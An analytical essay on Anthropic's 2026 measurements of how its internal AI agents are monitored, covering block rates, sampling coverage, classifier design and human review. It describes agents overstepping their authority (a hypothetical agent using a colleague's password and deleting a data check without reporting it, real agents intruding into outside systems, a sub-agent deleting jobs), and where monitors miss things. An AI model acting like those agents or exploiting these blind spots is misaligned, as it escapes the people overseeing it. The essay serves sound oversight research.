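# Anthropic's measurement of how well AI agents doing AI research are overseen

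## What Anthropic published in September 2026 and why

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* ("frontier labs" are the companies that build the most capable models). It reports three measurements of how Anthropic builds its models, including one of oversight. Claude now does a good part of the company's own research and engineering, often with nobody watching each step. With the oversight measurement, Anthropic attempts to quantify how well it can follow what Claude does in that work and stop it where necessary.

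### Agents, transcripts and monitors

The Claude that does this work is an *agent*, an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little or no human input between steps. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for the next question after each answer. Anthropic warned in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that the autonomy that makes agents useful also gives them more room to misread what a user wants.

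In a hypothetical case, a data pipeline (a chain of programs that collects and cleans raw text for training a model) fails overnight. In the morning, an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the error logs, finds that the cleaning program can't handle a file whose format has changed, rewrites a few lines, tests the fix on a small sample and restarts the pipeline. The engineer sees only the original request and the agent's short report.

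Real cases look much like it. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI building AI, describes one in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic estimates would normally take two or three days.

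Suppose the pipeline agent does two things that the engineer would never have allowed. It finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses it to open a folder it has no permission to read. It also gets the cleaning program running partly by deleting a check that throws out damaged records. Neither step requires malice. Repairing a pipeline is a narrow task, and when Anthropic looked into several incidents from the summer of 2026, one of the faults it named was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

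The *transcript* is the stored record of the run: the engineer's request, what the agent wrote, every command it ran and what came back.

An *online monitor* is an automated check on an agent's actions as they happen, and it can block them. The command containing the colleague's password goes to the monitor first, and if the monitor classes it as unauthorised access, the command doesn't run. The monitor is often a language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, says it is now common for such a model to review the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. Anthropic built such a monitor for its test environments in August 2026. When a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, this monitor blocks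 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

An *offline monitor* is an automated review that reads transcripts after the work is over and flags some of them. When the agent deleted the check on damaged records, the change may have looked like any other edit. With the whole transcript available, an offline monitor can compare that edit with the agent's closing report, which leaves it out, and flag the run. A person then reads the transcript, judges whether the behaviour is a concern and decides how to respond. The Centre for the Governance of AI describes this sequence in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Offline review comes too late to prevent the problem, and by then the pipeline may have been passing damaged records into training data for hours.

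People come last in this chain, and they mostly see what the monitors pass to them. If neither monitor flags the pipeline agent, its transcript is stored with the uneventful ones. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models. So when Anthropic reports on its oversight of AI, it is largely reporting on how AI systems monitor other AI systems.

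### From the June report to the September post

Anthropic's June report described how much of its work it had already handed over to Claude. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines, not their quality. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model.

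More important for oversight, the people who check the code became a bottleneck. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If you speed up one part of a process, the parts you haven't sped up increasingly limit the overall pace. A company in that position can make its agents wait for human reviewers or have machines do some of the reviewing. Anthropic already had a Claude reviewer that checked proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they were merged.

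Anthropic ended the June report by saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and that it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verifying this would be hard because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

Events over the summer made the question more pressing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for a security test, had got into real computer systems without authorisation. In a worse incident, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Employees of frontier AI companies also signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government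 to support an international effort on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the September post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

Anthropic's chief executive then argued for slowing down as well, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents with the same defects and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

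Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and studying them taught little. By 2026 the models had become, in the essay's phrase, "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing here means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it, without requiring a halt to training. The plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with trying to bring in authoritarian governments.

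Amodei's essay was out by Saturday 12 September, when Puel (2026) presented the full text to readers of the French review *Le Grand Continent* in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. The measurements followed on the Thursday. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, treated them as adding detail to Amodei's plan. That seems right, because an agreement to slow down needs some way to tell how fast everyone is developing AI.

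On the day the post appeared, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same objection applies to the measurements, because Anthropic chose what to count, did the counting and published the results when a reputation for care was worth money to it. The figures may still be accurate, but their value to anyone else depends on outside checks. Anthropic says that the evaluators it plans to bring in will monitor figures like these.

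### Three measurements and a reason

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the post, and Jack Clark set the direction of the research. Favaro and Wright are from the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. Park also mentions a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements.

The automation measurement grades Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D) by how large a part Claude plays. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work. The oversight measurement concerns the company's ability to "oversee and intervene in" what agents do on its systems. The compute measurement shows how the company uses its computing power, including for safety research. In one week of July, safety research accounted for 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D.

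Anthropic says it published because the public knows much less than the labs do. In a passage that Wheatley quotes, the company wrote that while the world considers slowing down, "we should do everything possible to minimize the gap". Society would then decide what to do with the information. Anthropic also described its methods so that other labs could produce the same figures.

Developers already publish a great deal about finished models, such as their scores on programming tests or the length of task they can complete. Park points out that the September post instead covers how models are made. Before it, outsiders could not find out how much of the work AI was doing inside a frontier lab, or whether anything would have caught an agent that misbehaved while doing it.

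Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had proposed measuring automation and oversight together before Anthropic did. They set out metrics in March, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, partly to find out whether people's ability to oversee AI R&D can keep up as the work accelerates. They argued that capability tests alone may not reflect how much automation happens in practice or what follows from it. Delegation also makes oversight harder. Wheatley reports that agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. The pipeline agent might give the log-reading to one sub-agent and the code to another, and an engineer who made a single request would then be responsible for several transcripts.

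### Operating figures with no overall score

Anthropic reports operating figures that a company can draw from its own logs, and does not give its oversight a grade. The figures include *coverage* (the share of all agent activity in the company that is monitored), the share of actions blocked, the speed of review and the amount of material that reaches a person.

In a made-up example, an agent in this pipeline runs 40 commands, all of them monitored. The online monitor blocks the one with the password. That night the offline monitor flags the transcript, and a person reads it two days later. This run adds 40 monitored actions, one blocked action, one human review and a two-day review delay to the measurements. These quantities have different units, and a single score would hide the fact that improving one can worsen another. For instance, a more sensitive offline monitor flags more transcripts,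 which gives the human reviewers a longer queue.

None of these counts measures how good the supervisors are at spotting trouble. For that you need cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Anthropic described an experiment of this type in the June report, on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method of supervision recovers:

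(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers spent about a week looking for better methods and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, though their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment does not test human reviewers, because the supervisor was a model and the humans and agents were competing to devise the better method. The percentages are meaningful because the results could be checked against correct answers, which nobody has during ordinary work at Anthropic.

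A direct test of human supervisors would also need transcripts with known misconduct. You could mix these, including the pipeline agent's, with ordinary transcripts and count how many of the misconduct cases the reviewers catch. Anthropic has a roughly similar figure for its automated code reviewer. A run over past changes showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

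The distinction matters because reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors about flawed training environments, the exercises in which a model learns by earning rewards. Staff took the warnings for false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A tally of completed reviews would have counted each of these mistakes as oversight.

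### Anthropic's caveats

Anthropic calls the figures a snapshot and expects them to change if developers coordinate on the pace of frontier AI. This is plausible, because a company with close rivals has a motive to let agents continue without waiting for a reviewer, and that motive weakens if the rivals slow down too. The September figures therefore describe oversight under competition and are a poor guide to how well Anthropic could oversee agents under an agreement to coordinate.

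The monitoring was also new. Anthropic had described its offline monitoring of internal coding agents in an April 2026 risk update, but did not extend it to most other internal uses of its frontier agents until August. Monitoring had been weak for evaluations, the tests a model goes through before release. The company watched some of the riskiest evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The oversight figures also date from August, when the monitoring system was still changing, so a rise or fall in later figures may reflect changes in the monitors rather than in how the agents behave.

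Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November, with principles for legislation. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It measures capability, not oversight, but Kaplan was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that links the two. Under that proposal, each lab would set limits on measures such as loss, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Someone would have to define that milestone and judge whether a lab had reached it, and a count of monitored agents and blocked actions would not be enough to decide either question.

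## Which agents are watched and how many actions are blocked

Anthropic's published oversight figures cover only the internal research platform that its staff use most, where about 30,000 agents were running at once in August 2026. Others can easily omit this limit when they repeat the figure. For example, 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the 30,000 as agents working inside the company, which a reader could take for a complete count.

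### Thirty thousand agents and a billion decisions

The 30,000 agents were all running at the same moment. The figure doesn't show how many agents Anthropic started during the month, because when one finishes a job in ten minutes, another can take its place. It also doesn't measure how much work the agents did, but 杨 reports that they made more than one billion decisions in August. A decision is presumably a step where an agent chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file.

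The two figures are consistent. If 30,000 agents had worked around the clock for all 31 days, each would have made about 33,000 decisions, or one every 80 seconds. That is a believable pace for an agent that reasons, runs a command and waits for the result. If 30,000 was the count at a busy moment and the average was half that, each agent would have made a decision every 40 seconds, which is also believable. Together the agents made about 370 decisions a second. People can't approve each step at that rate, so most of the blocking has to be automatic.

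The company's coverage also depends on how much agents do on other systems, so neither figure measures it. A billion monitored decisions in August would be 91% coverage if Anthropic's agents made 1.1 billion decisions that month, but only 20% if they made five billion.

### What runs outside the platform

The September oversight figures exclude Anthropic's agents on other internal platforms, in test environments and in training runs. Anthropic covered these settings at the end of August, in its account of what it changed after the summer's incidents. Oversight arrangements differ from one setting to another.

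Test environments have the blocking monitor that Anthropic built in August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a similar monitor for training. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, training may teach the model to avoid getting caught, so Anthropic modified the training monitor to avoid creating that incentive. Most training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. For most other internal platforms, the August change was to extend offline monitoring.

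Outside organisations also test Anthropic's unreleased models, often in their own environments. Anthropic has asked those that work with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously, and to stop the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

Anthropic also watches agents outside its main research platform, but the September block rate doesn't cover them. This is a serious limit, because models misbehaved during evaluations in some of the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes.

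There is also the question of what it means for a monitor to "cover" a system. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers from its own models, gives the rates at which its two offline monitors sampled different kinds of internal traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, sets them out:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it samples |
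|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent programs | The model's output | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All remaining traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

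These rates predate the August extension. A company could truthfully describe all five kinds of traffic as monitored, even though they have very different chances of having misconduct caught. If each instance of misconduct appears in a single output and the monitor picks outputs at random, then at a sampling rate of 25% the misconduct has to occur three times before the monitor is more likely than not to have read an instance. At 0.2% it has to occur about 350 times. Sampling at that rate can detect misconduct that is common to many agents, but it will almost certainly miss a single instance.

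A useful coverage figure would therefore come with the sampling rate for each type of traffic. It would also distinguish online from offline monitoring.

The Risk Report also describes unmonitored agents. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted many jobs. Staff found out about the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

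If Anthropic had calculated coverage from its monitoring logs, it would have left these agents out of both the number monitored and the total, because the logs had no record of them. Such a calculation can produce 100% coverage while unmonitored agents are working on the company's most sensitive machines. The total has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitors. One such source is the records of the servers that run the models, since every agent has to call a model, whichever platform its user prefers.

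Anthropic is building controls at that level to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The controls could also make it easier to produce a reliable total.

### A classifier that never ran

A system that a company has listed as covered may have no working safeguard. From May 2025 until April 2026, according to the Risk Report, Anthropic's classifiers for biological risks never ran on the traffic from outside contractors who provide human feedback on Claude. A classifier is a program that sorts material into categories, in this case to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the gap at eleven months.

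About 50,000 people worked in this pipeline, and only the vendors that supplied them had vetted them. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the log of the classifiers' warnings, so the outage left no suspicious entries to review. After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search the transcripts it still held. The model flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

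This safeguard checked people's requests and was unrelated to the agents in the September figures, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way. If Anthropic had calculated a block rate for the contractor pipeline, it would have been zero in every one of those months, just as it would have been if the classifier had been on and nobody had asked for anything dangerous. A coverage figure could also have counted the pipeline as covered if it was based on a list of places where the classifier was supposed to run.

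Two fairly easy checks would expose an outage like this. Staff can compare the number of outputs the model servers produced with the number the classifier scored. Within weeks, that comparison would have shown millions of contractor exchanges produced and none scored. Staff can also send a harmless test request that the classifier should block to every pipeline each day, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. An outside assessor judging a coverage figure could ask for the results of both checks and the date the company last found a gap.

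Searches of old transcripts can also be incomplete. When Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, it missed a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators inside AI companies to test six claims. The first is about coverage: the company should be able to show that monitors run everywhere it deploys AI internally. A separate claim, that those monitors would detect a rogue agent, needs different evidence.

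### One decision in 47,000

On the research platform, the online monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of August's decisions, or 0.002%. That is roughly 21,000 blocks out of a billion decisions in the month, or 4,800 a week. At the pace worked out above, a single agent running day and night would be blocked about once every six weeks. 杨 points out that this figure is only the share of decisions the monitor stopped, not the share that were mistaken or dangerous.

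A monitor can check an action before it happens or a few seconds later. A late check can still halt a ten-hour training job, but it can't restore a deleted file or recall data that an agent has already sent to an outside server. The two blocking monitors that Anthropic has described in most detail, one for test environments and one in its coding product, both decide before the action runs. 杨 also writes of decisions that the monitor intercepted. The August blocks therefore most likely stopped actions before they ran, though Anthropic says it is measuring the ability to intervene, which would fit either timing.

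The unit of counting has a surprisingly large effect on the result. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions a customer whose engineers looked through their sessions with Claude's coding agent and found that roughly 10% of them included a blocked action. Next to one in 47,000, that seems like a torrent of blocks. But a session contains many actions. If a monitor blocks 0.4% of actions, and blocks fall independently of one another, then a session of only 26 actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one:

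1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁶ ≈ 0.10

At Anthropic's August rate, a session would need nearly 5,000 decisions to reach the same 10%. A company could correctly report a block rate of either 0.4% or 10% from the same month of one monitor's logs. Two companies can't compare their block rates until they agree whether to count actions, sessions or whole tasks.

### How a blocking monitor decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the best public description of such a monitor. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier gives or refuses permission instead. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the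 user's environment.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Simple rules let the agent read and search files, because this changes nothing. They also let it edit files inside its project, where version control (a record of every change to the code) lets people review the edits later. The classifier checks all other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

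In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. It judges whether the user authorised an action, based on the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something, and it removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

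The classifier works in up to two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if it passes this stage. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and the second decision determines whether the action runs. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also increased the share of dangerous actions missed in a separate small test set from 6.6% to 17%.

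The classifier first compares the action with a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as mass deletion, disabling logs or pushing changes past a required review. It then checks whether an exception applies, and finally whether the user consented. Anthropic made the consent check deliberately strict, so anything the agent does on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

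In the earlier example, the engineer asked the pipeline agent for a repair and never mentioned a colleague's password, so the classifier should refuse the command that uses it. The agent then receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person what to do, or ends the run if no one is available. But when the agent deletes the check on damaged records, it is editing a file inside its own project. That edit would take effect without going through a classifier, which is a good reason to have offline review as well.

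Suppose 24 of this agent's 40 commands are reads and searches, 10 are edits inside the project, and 6 go to the classifier, which blocks 1. The block rate is 1 in 40 if you count everything the agent did, and 1 in 6 if you count only what the classifier judged. Anyone who publishes a block rate should say which total they used, since the rate over all commands can fall simply because agents read more files.

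Auto mode is a natural candidate for the monitor that produced the September figure, because it guards some agents at Anthropic. In August, when listing the safeguards that accompany offline monitoring, the company wrote that the most autonomous forms of internal use run either in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or under auto mode's classifiers. The link to the September figure is still an inference, and the numbers don't support the simplest version of it.

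Wrongly blocking 0.4% of a billion decisions would have produced about four million false alarms in August. Anthropic counted about 21,000 blocks of every kind, about 190 times fewer. For the figures to match, no more than one decision in 190 could have reached the classifier, which seems very low for research work, since it involves so many shell commands. Anthropic may be using a newer or more permissive version of the classifier internally, or a different monitor. For now, the published error rates for auto mode shouldn't be applied to the monitor on the research platform.

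### The same block rate with 2,000 misses or 90,000

The block rate by itself can't show how many harmful actions got past the monitor. Blocks come from two sources, the harmful actions that the monitor catches and the harmless ones that it stops by mistake:

blocks = (catch rate × harmful actions) + false alarms

Only the number of blocks is public. The other three quantities can vary widely and still produce the same total, as in these invented cases, each with a billion decisions:

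| | Few harmful actions, good monitor | Many harmful actions, poor monitor | Even more harmful actions, poor monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful actions blocked | 18,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| False alarms | 3,300 | 11,300 | 3,300 |
| **Total blocked** | **21,300** | **21,300** | **21,300** |
| **Harmful actions missed** | **2,000** | **90,000** | **162,000** |

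All three companies would report one block in 47,000 decisions. At the first, the monitor works and agents rarely attempt anything harmful, but at the other two, nine in ten harmful actions succeed.

People could review a sample of the blocks to judge how many were justified, but this would not reveal the actions that the monitor should have blocked and didn't. Reviewers would uphold 85% of the blocks in the first company and 47% in the second, so the second would have reason to worry. But they would also uphold 85% in the third, where the monitor is usually right when it blocks and hardly ever blocks.

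Finding the catch rate takes a test with known misconduct, just as it would for human reviewers. The test needn't be large. With 200 harmful actions, a monitor that catches 90% would stop about 180 of them, and one that catches 10% would stop about 20. Chance can't plausibly account for a difference of that size. The catch rate and the share of blocks that reviewers uphold are together enough to estimate the misses:

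misses = blocks × share upheld × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

For the first company, this gives 21,300 × 0.845 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 2,000. For the second, it gives 21,300 × 0.469 × 0.9 / 0.1, or about 90,000.

The estimate depends on how realistic the test actions are, because invented misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts to smuggle out data, but 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. These were different kinds of misconduct, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitors with artificial attacks, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge the monitors' overall effectiveness from what the two companies publish.

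As a second check, reviewers could read a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. In the second company, about one allowed action in 11,000 is harmful. A sample of 33,000 would contain three harmful actions on average, and only about one such sample in twenty would contain none. Finding none would be fairly strong evidence that the rate of harmful actions is lower than one in 11,000. But the sample would be too small to confirm a rate as low as the first company's, one in 500,000, which would require reading millions of actions. Reviewers might also miss harmful actions, because a single command can look innocent out of context.

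The September figure still sets upper limits on both correct and mistaken blocks. The monitor stopped at most about 21,000 harmful actions on the platform in August, and it wrongly interrupted the agents at most once in every 47,000 decisions, so it can't have been much of a nuisance to the researchers. So few blocks could mean that the monitor is excellent or that it is lenient. Leniency is a real possibility, because in auto mode, which has two stages, the stage that removed most of the false alarms also let more of the dangerous actions through.

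### When the rate goes up or down

If Anthropic's next report gives one block in 94,000 decisions, half the August rate, the good news could be that agents are attempting fewer things they shouldn't. But the monitor may also have become worse at recognising those attempts. This is plausible because Taylor and colleagues found in pre-deployment tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. A third possibility is that agents attempt the same things and the monitor works as well as before, but agents split their work into smaller steps. The same 21,000 blocks spread over two billion decisions would halve the rate.

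A rising rate is just as ambiguous. Agents may be overstepping their instructions more often, or Anthropic may have tightened the rules or extended the monitor to a platform where the work is riskier. Extending the monitor would improve oversight, but it would make the agents' behaviour look worse on a chart. Retries also inflate the total. An agent that is refused and then tries two more forbidden variants of the same step adds three blocks for what was really one attempt.

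The share of actions a monitor flags can depend on what it reads. In one analysis of Anthropic's cyber incidents, a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

The most useful additional number for narrowing down these explanations would be the catch rate on a fixed set of test actions, which the company would rerun whenever it changed the monitor or gave its agents a new model. If the block rate halves while the catch rate stays at 90%, the monitor probably hasn't become worse at detecting bad actions. If the catch rate has dropped from 90% to 45%, the weaker monitor could account for most of the fall in blocks. The company would need to add new cases from time to time, since new models may go wrong in new ways, and it should report results on the old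 and new cases separately.

Breaking the block rate down by type of action would show when the agents' work has changed. File reads, shell commands and requests to outside servers carry very different risks, and the overall rate can fall because agents are doing more of the safest kind. Anthropic should also count distinct attempts alongside blocks, so that one agent trying the same blocked action three times isn't mistaken for three agents trying it once each.

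When Anthropic replaces the monitor, it could run the old and new versions on the same month of transcripts and publish both block rates. Statisticians do something similar when they revise the basket of goods behind a price index, so that people don't mistake a change of method for a change in prices. If the old monitor would have blocked 21,000 actions and the new one 35,000, readers would know how much of the next month's increase came from the new monitor.

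Without numbers like these, it is unclear whether a higher or lower block rate is better. A company could halve its rate by making its monitor less strict, or double it by making the monitor stricter, without any change in how its agents behave. If a manager or regulator sets a target for the rate, the people who tune the monitor have a reason to adjust its strictness just to meet the target.

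## How much of the agents' work a person reviews

People at Anthropic read about 50 high-priority cases a week from its internal agents. According to press accounts of the September figures, the offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies it reviews 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a person reads roughly one in every one to two million.

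| Stage | Transcripts per week | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50–100 million | |
| Flagged by the offline monitor | About 100,000 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Read by a person as high priority | About 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

Park gives the figure of 50 human reviews in a summary and also puts coverage on the platform at 100% for August. A company can monitor everything its agents do while people review almost none of it.

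### Short transcripts and a fixed number of readers

The average transcript must be short. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, or only two to five per transcript, whereas the pipeline agent ran 40 commands. One explanation is that Anthropic stores each sub-agent's run separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the material searched included sub-agent logs. Another explanation is that the offline monitor also covers transcripts from other platforms, whose decisions aren't part of the billion.

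Splitting a job this way can hide misconduct. If the pipeline agent gives the code to a sub-agent and writes the closing report itself, the deleted check is in one transcript and the report that leaves it out is in another. A monitor that reads transcripts one at a time can't compare the two. A company that publishes a flag rate should therefore say whether its monitor reads all the transcripts from a job together.

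The figure of 50 cases also appears in the August Risk Report, which covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is, a second automated stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to AI control researchers, who work on containing models that might be trying to cause harm. The September figure may repeat the same estimate. But if the number stayed at 50 while the agents took on more work, it probably reflects how many cases the researchers have time for. It would then be 50 in good weeks and bad, and couldn't be used to judge the agents' behaviour. It would help to know how many cases met the standard for high priority, as well as how many cases people read.

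People also review the actions that the online monitor blocks, reportedly within a week. It is unclear whether they review every block or only a sample. The monitor blocks about 4,800 actions a week, and Park's table lists about 50 human-reviewed cases a week. If those are all the cases people review, they read at most about one block in a hundred. But the table may omit some reviews, since four people working full-time could review all 4,800 blocks at two minutes each. A company could truthfully claim a one-week review time in either case, so it should publish the number of blocks reviewed along with the review time.

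Engineers also see some of the agents' work when they review code changes before merging them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these reviews among its blocking measures. But a code review covers only the change, so an engineer who approved the pipeline fix would not learn from the review that the agent had used a colleague's password.

### What each step costs

Somebody has to decide how suspicious a transcript must look before the monitor flags it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar choice in Anthropic's search for misuse in customers' conversations. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Its answer includes the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the method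 catches 78% of the potentially harmful ones and 94% of those with high priority. A conversation counts as potentially harmful if a stronger classifier flagged it, so harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifier miss don't lower these figures.

A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for Anthropic's internal agents. Over 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, it would produce 500,000 to a million false alarms, five to ten times the total of 100,000 flags. Even if all those flags were mistakes, the offline monitor's false alarm rate would be at most about 0.2%. Making a monitor's threshold stricter means it misses more. The higher catch rate for high-priority conversations suggests that the misses would mostly be milder cases, but a case that looks mild, such as deleting one check on damaged records, can still matter.

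Copying the method for internal agents would also be a problem because Claude would be judging Claude's own conduct, whereas Zhang and colleagues use Claude to judge the conduct of customers in conversations.

A company can set a lower threshold for flagging if a machine reads what gets flagged. In the search for internet access, the first stage looked for simple signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed all 9.2 million. Anthropic says this found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. But a second stage can also discard real cases, as auto mode's second stage does. In the offline pipeline, filtering and ranking leave one in every 2,000 flagged cases.

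A hypothetical week shows how much depends on these later steps. Suppose 10,000 of 100 million transcripts contain real misconduct, and the monitor catches 80% of them. Its 100,000 flags then include 8,000 real cases and 92,000 false alarms. People who read 50 flags find about four real cases if they choose at random, or 50 if the flags are perfectly ranked. Either way, at least 7,950 of the flagged real cases go unread. If the monitor caught 9,000 cases instead, people would find hardly any more, but ten times as many readers could find ten times as many.

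Reading so few cases matters less if many cases share a cause. A person who reads one transcript in which an agent deletes a failing check may be able to fix the instruction that caused it, which could prevent thousands of repeats. The ranking should therefore favour unfamiliar cases as well as severe ones. A few of the 50 weekly places, perhaps ten, should also go to flags picked at random from lower down the list. That would be 520 flags a year. If 8% of flags are real, as in the example, reviewers would find about 40 real cases and learn what the ranking was leaving out.

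Hiring more reviewers is expensive. At an hour per case, one person would need slightly more than a working week to review 50 cases. Reading all 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people a full working week. A company could cut the time per case, but reviewers would then have to judge long transcripts from extracts or from the monitor's explanation, which might be wrong.

A week's wait for human review does little harm if the online monitor has already blocked the action, but in the pipeline case it could mean another week of damaged records. Companies should measure the delay from when the agent acts. If they measure it from the flag, they can report a one-week delay and leave out the months before anyone noticed, such as those between the January cyber incident and Anthropic's discovery of it in August.

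### How much there is to find

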